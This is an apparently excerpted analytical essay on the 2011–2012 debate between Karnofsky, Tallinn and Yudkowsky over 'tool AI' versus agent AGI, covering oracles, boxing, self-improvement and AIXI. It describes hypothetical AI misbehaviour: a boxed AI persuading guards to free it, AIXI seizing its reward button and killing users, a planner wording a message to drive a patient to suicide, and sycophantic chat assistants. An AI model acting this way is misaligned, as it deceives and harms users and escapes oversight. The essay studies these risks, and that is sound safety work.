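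Watson can run as an agent or as a tool. On *Jeopardy!* it chose an answer and spoke it, which Karnofsky called "agent mode". As a tool, it can display its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky believed that every application he knew of could easily run as a tool, including Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka. A commenter under the essay objected that Siri was already an agent by this definition, since it carried out some tasks on the web for its user. That is a fair correction to the list, but Karnofsky claimed only that such programs could run as tools.

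The definition depends on programmers being able to separate the code that scores actions from the code that executes them, so that they can replace the second with code that displays the results. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that all intelligence works by scoring possible actions before taking any of them. He allowed that some routes to AGI, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding it, might rule out a tool. But nobody could write a utility function into a machine like that either, so Friendliness theory would be no use for it. He challenged the institute to name a route that would let designers choose a machine's goals but not replace "execute" with "display".

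The neural networks behind current chatbots don't keep a list of actions and scores that a programmer can read, so the first step is much harder to isolate than it is in a route planner. Developers can still decide whether a person reads the network's output or another program executes it, which preserves part of the distinction between a tool and an agent.

### The Google Maps AGI, line by line

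Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier, in the e-mails that Karnofsky and Tallinn exchanged after their telephone call. On 18 May 2011 he sent Tallinn a sketch of a "Google Maps AGI", which they shortened to GMAGI. He wrote it in pseudo-code, an outline that looks like a program but isn't meant to run. It has five parts:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function *u*. This part has to understand what the user wants about as well as a person would.
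2. Take each action *a* from a fixed list of possible actions, and use a prediction function *f* to work out its outcome from the data: *o* = *f*(*a*, D). The data set is also fixed, and is larger than any human could process.
3. Score the outcome by calculating *u*(*o*).
4. If the score is higher than the best one so far, store it together with the action.
5. After the last action on the list, report the stored one. The report breaks it into smaller steps and shows what would happen at different times and under different assumptions, much as a map shows a route.

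The program thus finds the action *a* with the largest *u*(*f*(*a*, D)) and describes it to the user.

The sketch contains a utility function, *u*, although Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool has no "driving utility function of any kind". The two statements are compatible if he meant to rule out only a utility function that drives the program's actions. Here *u* ranks the options for a single request, and the user can replace it with the next request. No line of the program acts on the world to raise *u*.

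The sketch is also cruder than the usual expected utility calculation, because *f* returns one outcome for each action instead of a probability for every possible outcome. A plan that would probably cure a disease but might start an epidemic could get the same score as a safe cure. The user would learn of the danger only if the report also showed less likely outcomes.

Karnofsky thought *f* was the only part that had to go beyond what humans and computers could already do. He expected researchers to discover how people turn data into predictions, then run the same method on faster hardware with more data. He asked Tallinn which part worried him, and Tallinn chose *f* too. The two men had defined the system as an AGI, so *f* had to be capable of almost anything, and Tallinn complained that it now hid all the potential problems.

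Karnofsky replied that people can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it. Computers calculate complicated formulas all the time, and he didn't see how one more could interfere with the world. This is a good reply if *f* is a formula that somebody has written down. But Karnofsky had described only its inputs and outputs, and Tallinn was worried about what might happen in between. Yudkowsky later found difficulties in the other parts of the sketch.

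Karnofsky made the definition more exact in a comment below *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, using AIXI as his example. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. No real computer could run it in full. Karnofsky imagined that someone had found a workable approximation. A tool version would do three things:

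- calculate the best policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do in each situation;
- print the policy in a form that people can read;
- answer questions about what the policy would do to this or that.

The tool would contain no procedure for carrying out the policy. Karnofsky also specified that the parts that print output and answer questions must follow fixed rules and not be driven by a utility function. In the essay, he had asked only for a "user-friendly" summary. The fixed rules matter because a program that chose its words for their effect on the reader would be acting on the world through the reader.

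### Boxed machines, oracles, genies and sovereigns

People in the field already used the name "oracle" for a machine that only answers questions. The LessWrong wiki page *Oracle AI* describes it as a superintelligent system with no ability to act in the world, and credits the name to Bostrom. In the 2011 telephone call, Karnofsky described a computer that would report the likely results of actions instead of acting, and said that some people called this Oracle AI. On 26 May he told Tallinn that he thought of the GMAGI as a form of oracle. In the 2012 essay, however, he wrote that a tool was "importantly different" from the oracles that people at the institute sometimes discussed.

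Karnofsky now had two kinds of oracle in mind, both with goals. One was an Unfriendly AI in a box. Its makers know or suspect that its goals conflict with theirs, so they cut it off from the world except for a channel through which it answers questions. It has a strong motive to escape, perhaps by persuading its guards to release it. The other was a machine with a utility function that makes it "wish" to answer questions helpfully. Karnofsky thought this function would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. In his view, a tool has no motives, so its makers don't need to confine it or give it Friendly goals.

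On 25 May, Tallinn introduced two more related categories, the genie and the sovereign, from a classification in a book Bostrom was then writing. A genie fulfills wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Both carry out their plans, so both are agents in Karnofsky's sense. Tallinn thought a trivial addition to the code would turn the GMAGI into either one.

Some readers of the 2012 essay thought Karnofsky had misused the word "oracle". One commenter insisted that it had always meant an AI with a utility function for answering questions, and that only Karnofsky took it to mean a hostile AI in a box. The commenter cited older discussions, including a 2007 e-mail by Yudkowsky. Another reader answered that the popular meaning hardly mattered, because Karnofsky had described both kinds of oracle, agreed that both were dangerous, and said he was proposing something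 else. A third asked why he had given an ordinary word like "tool" such an esoteric meaning.

Published writers used the term "oracle" more loosely than either side of this dispute suggested. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The definition doesn't mention a box or a utility function, but the paper is largely about methods of controlling such a machine, and Karnofsky read it as assuming that the machine was an agent. Arbital, a later reference site on AI safety, gives him some support, since it says that people often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat oracles and boxing as the same subject.

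*Superintelligence 15*, an online reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his final scheme. The scheme lists tools alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns, but the guide adds that an oracle could be a tool that does not behave like an agent. By that usage, Karnofsky was right to call the GMAGI a form of oracle in 2011, and right to say in 2012 that it differed from the oracles with goals that worried the institute.

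The dispute about the word distracted from the factual question of whether a machine can give superhumanly good answers without having goals. Yudkowsky had addressed this in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which Karnofsky called the closest thing to a public discussion of tools that he had seen. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn, pick out what matters in its data, and find the right answer among an enormous number of wrong ones. Karnofsky found this vague. Google Maps also picks a good route out of an enormous number of bad ones, and he saw no explanation of why more powerful software couldn't work the same way.

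### The advantages he claimed, and the danger he conceded

Karnofsky accepted that a tool could make mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question and ranking the wrong answer first. But he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose, and he thought users could inspect its reasoning and predictions. He therefore thought a tool would be much safer than an agent, while still being extraordinarily useful.

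One use of a tool was to test goals before giving them to an agent. If designers first gave a tool the goal of ending all suffering, it would display a plan to kill everything that can suffer, and they could change the goal and try again. Without the tool, they would have to find the flaw by thought alone or discover it after launching the agent. This was Karnofsky's remedy for the lack of feedback he had complained of in objection 1.

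The test can expose a bad utility function, because the plan that scores best will look horrible to a person reading it. It is much less likely to expose a bad model of the world, because the display relies on the same model. If the model wrongly treats a drug as harmless, the display will show healthy people taking it. The procedure in Karnofsky's AIXI comment partly addresses this problem. After a policy looked safe on the screen, people would carry it out by other means, and they would repeat the cycle until they were confident in the program. They could then compare its predictions with what happened, provided that the early policies were modest enough for people to survive a mistake.

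He also expected a tool to help with Friendliness itself, perhaps enough to make all earlier work on the theory unnecessary. Bostrom had already raised the idea of consulting a limited machine first. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list message, he suggested that a wise person could ask an Oracle questions whose answers would make later steps safer. He thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that would transform the world.

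Karnofsky and Tallinn both knew that someone could ask unwise questions. In one of their published e-mails, dated 13 May 2011, Karnofsky agreed that the GMAGI would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. He was more afraid of a person using it to take control of the world than of someone connecting it to a goal like making paperclips. A greedy owner would ask it for superweapons. In his view, even one day's lead over everyone else could be decisive, so the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win.

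Karnofsky thought the GMAGI would be safe if its user had good intentions, particularly if the user was willing to let other people impose checks and balances. He thought Friendliness theory would not help with a malicious user, who would ignore it. Tallinn agreed that the GMAGI was unsafe, but concluded that the institute's work would make it more likely that people who cared about safety built it. Those people would also benefit from whatever safety techniques the institute had developed.

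### Tallinn's three cases and the question of self-improvement

Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to believed that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. If they were right, nobody would get the chance to build a tool.

Karnofsky had answered this on 12 May 2011 with an analogy from arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight, once someone had programmed them to do it, and they never had to rewrite themselves. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program a computer to do that too. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario that he "hadn't even considered". The next day he divided the possibilities for a limited oracle of this kind into three cases:

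- The oracle can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought it would then be no more powerful than its creators, so its arrival would not count as a hard takeoff.
- The oracle can predict the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and it makes them in order to become more powerful. This is the classic hard takeoff.
- The oracle could improve itself but refrains.

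In Tallinn's first version of the last case, the oracle didn't improve itself because its makers had built in protective mechanisms. Karnofsky asked why it would need any. He was picturing a program instructed only to calculate a prediction and print it. Tallinn accepted the correction and broadened the case to cover an oracle that doesn't improve itself for any reason, including the lack of a "drive" to do so. He still considered it unstable and thought the self-improving machine more likely, because developers could more easily build a superintelligent program with help from its early versions.

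Karnofsky's intuition was the opposite. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because the rules are fully known and the computer can simulate millions of games. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to learn general intelligence the same way. Otherwise, its makers would have to tell it how to judge whether a change to its code was an improvement, and if they understood intelligence well enough to do that, they could build the GMAGI directly. He concluded that a computer better than people at writing an AGI was probably an AGI already.

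Karnofsky even doubted that the finished machine could improve its own way of predicting if its makers had copied it from people. He argued that evolution had developed the human method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which the machine could not repeat. Tallinn replied that human thought evolved recently and so is probably far from the best possible. He added that evolution had selected for the survival of genes, not for good reasoning, and had to work with very unsuitable materials. Karnofsky accepted some of this and concluded that there was a substantial chance the machine could improve its method and a substantial chance it could not.

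Later AI systems have weakened part of Karnofsky's argument. He told Tallinn that people had written nearly all useful superhuman programs themselves, and that chess programs had not taught themselves from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat the best chess program of the day. But Karnofsky had said that trial and error could work in chess, so AlphaZero doesn't refute his view that general intelligence would be different. The large language models that came later are a more serious problem for his argument, because developers trained them on huge amounts of text without first working out how people think and without a perfect simulation of the world. The developers still direct the training themselves, but they did not need the deep understanding that he expected to come first.

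By 2012 Karnofsky had a further answer, which does not depend on how hard self-improvement is. People could put a tool through self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence, and the result would be a new tool. This shows that self-improvement and agency are separate ideas, but not that the new version would really be a tool. People would have to check that after each round, in code they might understand less and less.

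At the end of the e-mails, Tallinn wrote that he understood Karnofsky to believe that, barring some disaster, it was at least 99% likely that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, *and* that it would have no side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of this combination below 10% because of "too many ANDs" alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough, and that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long string of conditions. He thought the institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once, while Tallinn thought the same of the GMAGI scenario. Counting the conditions can't settle this disagreement unless both sides agree on how likely each one is.

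### Whether gathering data is already acting

To improve its answer, a machine may need more information, and getting information is a kind of action. Tallinn raised this in the telephone call, saying that the process of calculating an answer had to be safe in itself and must not, for example, turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce or check the result.

A week later Tallinn proposed a test for anyone who believed they had designed a safe oracle. The designer should consider what it would do with a really hard question, such as whether P = NP. This is the open problem of whether, roughly, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Tallinn assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which it had found the answer, that it would have powerful parts working toward that future, and that it might know the laws of physics better than people do.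 He wanted the designer to name the mechanism that would prevent harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied only that the test sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe.

Under Karnofsky's definition, a tool takes its data set D as fixed. If the data are too thin to settle the question, the program finishes its list of actions and reports a poor answer, because nothing in its instructions makes it prefer a future in which it has a better answer. Karnofsky allowed it a few simple actions that people had approved in advance, such as running a Google search. If it calculated that more data would help, it would explain what to collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

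This definition works, but it makes the tool slow and sometimes leaves it without the data it needs. No fixed data set contains the results of experiments nobody has done, so a tool asked to cure a new disease might have to suggest one trial after another and wait for people to run each one. Karnofsky expected users to relax the rule gradually. Once they had seen that the tool's requests for a certain kind of data were always sensible, they might let it collect such data without asking. He saw this as learning from experience, one domain at a time. It also means that a system can change from a tool to an agent in small steps.

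### A tool whose advice is always followed

A planning program that only displays its plans is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, even if a company's managers carry out whatever it recommends without reading the explanation. In that case, its top-ranked plans all take effect, just as they would if the program were an agent.

Let *d* be the probability that the plan ranked first is disastrous, and *q* the probability that a person who sees a disastrous plan rejects it. An agent causes a disaster with probability *d*, and a tool with probability *d*(1 − *q*). If *d* is 10% and *q* is 90%, the tool reduces the risk from 10% to 1%. If nobody reads the plans, *q* is zero and the tool is as dangerous as the agent. The protection comes from the reviewer, whom the two-step definition allows but does not require. Even a careful reviewer may help little if the plan is too complicated to judge.

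Even with an obedient user, the program in Karnofsky's sketch differs from an agent because it scores plans but not the different ways of describing them. Its scoring doesn't reward misleading the managers, even though they would believe anything it told them. If the programmers changed it to choose whichever message would lead to the highest P, it would still produce only words on a screen, but it would be an agent whose actions were messages.

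The online discussion *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape* contains a comic example in which someone asks a superintelligent Google Maps for the fastest route to McDonald's. Sending an answer can't by itself turn the user's home into a McDonald's, but if the machine could hypnotize people by text, it could get the user to do the conversion. One participant suggested that whether it would do this would depend on the technical details of its utility function. If the function scores only the travel time of routes on the existing map, hypnosis wouldn't improve the score. If it scores how far the user ends up from a McDonald's after reading the message, hypnosis could be the best answer available.

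Karnofsky's requirement that fixed rules produce the display excludes the hypnotist by definition, but it does not rule out problems in the first step, where the program searches for a plan. *Superintelligence 16*, the guide to Bostrom's section on tools, summarizes Bostrom's argument as roughly that a strong enough search process amounts to a goal. A search that can invent new methods to find better plans does much more than look up the largest number on a list. The guide also gives the opposite intuition, that tools are safer because people can see much more of what they are doing, and that an agent is unlikely to emerge inside today's problem-solving software while it searches. Karnofsky's definition fits that software well, but he needed it to fit a machine that could out-think its makers, who might not be able to follow its search.

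## Whether a tool would be safe: Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had described a tool as showing its plan to a person and then stopping. Yudkowsky's June 2012 response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, mostly concerns how a machine finds a plan and how it gets a person to understand it, steps that Karnofsky's description passes over quickly. Yudkowsky thought that much of the danger lay in these steps, and that a team building a safe tool would face largely the same problems as a team building a safe agent. He called the tool design a "planning Oracle" and allowed that it might turn out to be the best one.

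### How a planner finds its answer

Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" scores every action on its list. No real planner can do this for anything complicated. If a plan has 50 steps with 10 options each, there are 10^50 possible plans, far too many for any computer to check.

The real Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Yudkowsky said that if he were designing it, he would begin with A* search (pronounced "A star"), a standard way of finding a path through a network. A* gives each junction *n* that it reaches a number:

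f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

Here g(*n*) is the travel time from the start to *n*, and h(*n*) is an estimate of the time from *n* to the destination. The program always continues from the junction with the lowest f. As long as h never overestimates, it finds the fastest route. On a large map this can still take too long, so programmers may use weighted A*, which replaces h(*n*) with *w* × h(*n*) for some *w* greater than 1. The program then favors junctions that look close to the destination.

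Suppose junction A is 10 minutes from the start and an estimated 28 from the airport, while junction B is 30 minutes from the start and an estimated 10 from the airport. Plain A* scores A at 38 and B at 40, so it explores A first. With *w* = 2, A scores 66 and B scores 50, so the program explores B first and may return a 40-minute route when a 38-minute one exists. The mathematics guarantees only that the route takes at most *w* times as long as the fastest.

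A traveler hardly minds a route two minutes slower than the best one, but Yudkowsky expected an AGI that plans in the real world to come nowhere near the best answer. Its plans would depend on its scoring rule and also on which plans its search method happened to produce easily. So someone who had checked the scoring rule carefully would still not know what sort of plan to expect.

His other example was Rubik's Cube. A computer can predict exactly what any sequence of turns will do to a cube, but finding a short solution is hard because there is no perfect measure of how far one position is from another. According to Yudkowsky, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

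Yudkowsky used this example to answer Karnofsky's idea that researchers might copy the human method of prediction and run it on faster hardware. The planning ability people are born with doesn't produce 20-move solutions, however fast it runs. People found those solutions by studying the cube's structure and writing a program that works quite differently from a human mind. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems must be able to do original computer science and write its own code.

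This is a good objection to the idea of one simple prediction method, but it proves less about tools in general. One commenter pointed out that automated theorem provers had already found results that no human had, without doing humanlike research or rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky himself noted that people solved the cube without modifying their own brains. The cube example shows that a powerful planner may need to invent and run new programs, and a person reviewing its final plan would not necessarily know what those programs had done.

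### The four unexplained parts, and the patient

Yudkowsky counted four parts of Karnofsky's sketch that were "magical", by which he meant that nobody had said how they worked:

- the part that understands what the user wants;
- the model of the world that predicts the consequences of an action;
- the planner that finds a good action without trying them all;
- the part that explains the chosen action to the user.

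Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued mostly about the world model. Yudkowsky gave more attention to how the tool would explain its results, which Karnofsky's sketch covers with a single command to report them. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a numerical rating at the end of each. If a planner claims that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves even whether the protein will fold as predicted.

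Karnofsky could answer that people can test a protein without understanding it, by trying it on cells and then on animals. But that works only for plans that people can easily try out in small pieces. If the plan is to reorganize a country's economy, the only real test may be to carry out the whole thing.

The designers might therefore add understandability to the score, so that plans the machine can explain score higher. Yudkowsky thought other things would then start to go wrong, and he borrowed an example from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine replies that he can't get rid of it, that he will certainly die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it has predicted that the patient will kill himself after reading it, which would end the disease at no treatment cost.

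As an invented example, suppose a machine gives each answer 100 points if the disease disappears, minus one point for every $1,000 spent. An honest recommendation of a $20,000 treatment that works nine times out of ten has an expected score of 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70. The message about certain death scores 100 − 0 = 100, so the machine would choose it. Requiring the machine to make only accurate predictions doesn't exclude the message, because the patient's reaction makes the prediction come true.

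Changing what the machine scores leads to other failures. If it scores how good the outcome is and ignores accuracy, the highest-scoring message may be a lie that gets the user to do something useful. If it scores how happy the user is, the highest-scoring message may be one that persuades the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a phrase like "explain the plan to the user" does not specify what the explanation is supposed to achieve. He did not claim that any of these failures was certain.

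Like the hypnotic map program, this machine chooses its words for their effects, which Karnofsky's fixed display procedure rules out. The disagreement is therefore about whether a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan well enough to be useful. If it could, the patient would be safe from this particular failure. Otherwise, the designers would have to let the machine work out what its reader will understand, which would make it similar to the machine in the example.

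### How much safer Yudkowsky thought a tool might be

Some readers thought the institute saw no real difference between a powerful tool and an agent. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* summarized this supposed view as "any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent", adapting Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic. The commenter thought the institute should state this as a theorem and prove it, and that failing to do so would support Karnofsky's doubts about its competence.

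Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe the statement. He thought a failed tool would look much like a failed agent, because in both cases the mathematics would do something other than what its designers intended. He also thought that calling the machine a tool would not make the right mathematics much easier to find. He added that he did not mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential".

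This is much weaker than the position many readers attributed to him. He conceded that a tool may be safer than an agent built with equal care, which was a large part of what Karnofsky had claimed. The two still disagreed about how much safer it would be and whether ordinary software development could make it safe enough.

### AIXI as a test case

Yudkowsky complained that people who propose safe designs usually describe them in English, and that when he points out a flaw, they answer that they meant something else. He offered to show a neutral judge how any sufficiently exact proposal would go wrong. He said Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, was a rare designer who had been exact enough. Karnofsky accepted the offer by proposing to print AIXI's best policy instead of carrying it out.

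The equation he chose comes from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), which he cited under an earlier title. AIXI runs in cycles. In each one it produces an output, such as a movement, and receives an input made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Leaving out the notation that keeps track of the cycles, the equation says that AIXI follows the policy

*p*\* = arg max over *p* of Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × V(*p*, *q*), with the sum running over *q*.

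The symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is a policy, a rule that fixes the next output for every possible history of inputs.
- *q* is a computer program that might describe the environment. The sum Σ includes every program that would have produced exactly the inputs AIXI has received so far, given its outputs.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of that program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) halves with each extra bit, so simple explanations of the world count for more.
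- V(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that policy *p* would collect in environment *q*, from the present cycle to the end of AIXI's lifetime.
- "arg max over *p*" picks out the policy for which the sum is largest.

For instance, suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight. With these relative weights, a policy that would earn 5 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is scores 4 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 20. A second policy that would earn 3 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer one scores 4 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 22. AIXI chooses the second policy because its larger reward under the longer program outweighs that program's lower probability.

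The sum covers an unlimited number of programs, so no computer can run AIXI in full. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reported that a limited approximation had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Karnofsky's proposal assumed a far better approximation.

AIXI itself could be dangerous because V counts the rewards that arrive as input, whatever causes them to arrive. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain, a teacher gives rewards by pressing a button, and the reward in each cycle is at most 1. Doing what the teacher likes might earn 800. Spending 50 cycles getting control of the button and then collecting the full reward in every remaining cycle earns 950. Yudkowsky said that after discussions with people from the institute, Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button.

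Yudkowsky's confident statement goes further than what Hutter published in February 2012. Hutter wrote that before letting such a robot loose, people must ask, among other things, whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. He also asked whether a pure reward maximizer would be friendly or a killer, and he called many of these questions unexplored. He thought AIXI probably would not tamper with its own reward system, since it would lose future reward if it died. Hutter may have conceded more in conversation.

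### Why printing the policy would not be enough

Yudkowsky had two main objections to the tool version. The first was that AIXI can't represent the kind of goal its users would have. A designer can replace the reward with any other quantity calculated from the machine's inputs, but not with a fact about the outside world. Users who wanted to cure a patient, for example, could only ask for inputs like those a cured patient would produce, and a plan to tamper with the camera might score just as well.

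Pointing to the patient inside AIXI's model of the world would not fix this, because AIXI has no single model and nothing in the programs it uses is labeled "patient". It averages over a vast number of these programs, which might describe the world in terms of atoms, quantum fields or something no person would recognize. All they have in common is that they predict AIXI's inputs correctly.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the Game of Life, a simulated universe in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. He wanted a formal description of a machine that would try to make gliders but could still discover for itself what its universe was made of. He said nobody knew how to write this description, even assuming unlimited computing power.

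His second objection was that people couldn't read the printed policy. AIXI's plans consist of raw outputs, like a long list of signals to motors, and the reasons for them are spread across all those programs. Karnofsky had allowed for this by adding a part that would answer questions about a policy's effects. Yudkowsky replied that every action has an enormous number of effects, so the machine must be able to pick out the ones its users care about. Suppose it proposes to free up storage space by overwriting everyone's music. Unless it can recognize that people value music, it may treat the loss as one more change to some files and leave it out of its answer, and a list of every change to every file would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

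Yudkowsky apologized for not having anything more cooperative to offer, and admitted that he didn't know how to describe Karnofsky's design formally either. This matters because his challenge to Karnofsky assumed that somebody else would supply the specification. He had shown that AIXI was a poor basis for a tool, but not that every other basis would fail in the same way. When Karnofsky pressed him, he said he hadn't meant to show that.

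### Ordinary software and "reference class tennis"

Karnofsky agreed that the two problems sounded very hard when Yudkowsky stated them abstractly, but said that programmers had dealt with both many times. Google Maps works from limited inputs, yet it makes good predictions about real roads. Karnofsky couldn't make sense of a printout of its calculations, but the map on the screen helps him see why it recommends a route and what else will happen on the way. Its developers got there by building programs, looking at the results and improving them, without first proving them safe. He asked why AGI should reverse this experience.

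Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was nowhere near as complex as a human brain. He offered a harder example, the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected, though neither man had checked, that the winners had good ways of examining its recommendations and had used them to improve it.

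Karnofsky then asked for examples of existing software that developers could not make safe by building and inspecting it, and had to make safe with something closer to proof in advance. Another commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. These are reasonable examples, since failures in both can do serious damage and be hard to notice in time. But even there, developers test parts of the program separately before running the whole.

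Yudkowsky objected to the form of the argument. A reference class is a set of past cases used to predict a new one, and he accused people of playing "reference class tennis" when each side kept returning to its own favorite set. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to other technologies that had improved at a steady exponential rate, and each was sure his comparison was the right one. Yudkowsky said he could have a more useful discussion with Bostrom, who looked much more favorably on oracles than he did, because the two of them would take a specific design and work out what it would do.

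One commenter objected that this allowed Yudkowsky to win the game while claiming not to play it, since he could dismiss any evidence from similar cases and insist on low-level details. The complaint has some force, because nobody had a specific design for an AGI in 2012, and without one, past cases are a large part of the available evidence. But they are good evidence only if they resemble the new case in the respect that matters. Google Maps is evidence that people can use a program without following its calculations. It isn't evidence that they would notice a bad plan from a machine much better at planning than they are, because nobody has had to do that with Google Maps.

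Yudkowsky also said his own plans for a Friendly AI required programmers to understand some parts of the machine as they built it. He expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and thought the plans might fail there. He wanted to slow the machine down so that people could monitor it, and to prefer methods whose reasoning a person could follow, so he needed much of what Karnofsky needed. An unreadable world model is a problem for tools, but it isn't a reason to prefer an agent, because an agent with the same faulty model can do damage before anyone has looked at a plan.

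### Whether the institute had overlooked an obvious idea

Karnofsky had written that the institute's failure to publish more about tools was among the things that bothered him most. Yudkowsky thought this showed a lack of perspective. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed tool AI as the obvious answer to the dangers of AI, and neither had the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Vernor Vinge. The leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gave three and a half pages to Friendly AI and related risks without mentioning tool AI. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines. Others had told the institute that Friendly AI was silly because there was an obvious alternative, but each proposed a different one.

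Yudkowsky also denied that software normally stops at giving advice. A computer moves data around in memory without its user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. People notice the programs that make suggestions because the suggestions are visible. This weakens Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software already works as a tool, and it raises the separate question of commercial pressure to build agents.

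One commenter objected that two prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, considered tool AI the most likely approach. Another argued that Yudkowsky had missed the point, because Karnofsky was suggesting that the institute look into tools as a possibly safer kind of AI, just as it was looking into Friendly AI. The commenter added that most researchers hadn't found Friendly AI obvious either, so by Yudkowsky's standard the institute should have dropped its own subject. The same commenter thought Yudkowsky had dismissed all tools on the basis of a small, especially dangerous group.

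A third reader thought of tools as programs for limited tasks, such as planning routes or deciding where to shelve products. Such programs don't need to model their users, and people could make them more capable one step at a time. This may be a sensible policy, but Yudkowsky was answering a different proposal. In his e-mails with Tallinn, Karnofsky had accepted that the Google Maps AGI would be a full AGI, and a map program's good behavior is weak evidence about how a machine that can answer almost any question would behave.

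Yudkowsky's reply shows that the institute hadn't ignored something obvious to everybody else. It is less successful in addressing what Karnofsky wanted the institute to do next. An organization that existed to study the dangers of AGI could reasonably have compared the main designs, including those its staff didn't favor, and Yudkowsky's long list of rival solutions suggests that a published comparison would have been useful.

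### The argument for specialists

Yudkowsky's last point, which he considered probably the most important, was that somebody has to judge whether a particular design is safe, whatever one thinks of tools. He argued that this takes skills people acquire only through years of study. He described a Friendly AI specialist as someone who looks at a set of equations and sees what a machine built on them would do in the real world. Reading the definition of AIXI, such a specialist notices that the machine will try to take over its reward channel. The specialist also notices that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, and so might drop an anvil on its own head without predicting any harm.

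Karnofsky had assumed that this expertise would be useless if people built a tool, and Tallinn had not disputed it. Yudkowsky strongly disagreed. He compared the assumption to thinking that someone who had learned to improve sales for an orange company could not do so for a banana company. He argued that a tool, like an agent, needs a model of the world and a way of finding the user in it. He granted that if people could build a superhuman planner that didn't modify itself, the team could do without some specialized mathematics about self-modifying programs, but he thought this would remove only one part of the work.

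The specialists would also have to say how much safer a system is when a person must approve its plans. Yudkowsky had thought about what people achieve when they approve a machine's suggestion, but said he had not made much progress on stating it precisely. Karnofsky's case for tools depends heavily on that human check, so this was a good question for the institute to work on. It was also fair to ask why an organization founded in 2000 had made so little progress on it.

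Yudkowsky compared his field to Karnofsky's. He said many people think charity evaluation is a waste of money because they believe they already know which cause is best, and they don't realize what they are missing. He asked Karnofsky to accept that AI might have as many traps for amateurs as philanthropy does.

The argument persuaded at least one reader who had sided with Karnofsky on several other points. But the same reader noticed that it doesn't fully support the institute's case for funding. Even if the world needs people who can evaluate AI designs, it may be a mistake to give money to this particular organization to train them. One commenter, unable to judge the technical claims, felt like a member of the public watching a political debate and agreeing with each side in turn. The claim that specialists know better gives laymen little to go on if they can't tell a real specialist from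 someone who only sounds confident.

### What chat assistants have shown

Chat assistants are a partial test of the dispute, because in their basic form they produce only text and the user decides what to do with it. Karnofsky had written that Google Maps has no reason to "trick" its user. Yudkowsky worried that a machine that chooses its words for their effect on people can do harm without acting directly.

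Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgments of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers as better, so a developer who relied on those ratings would make the flattery worse.

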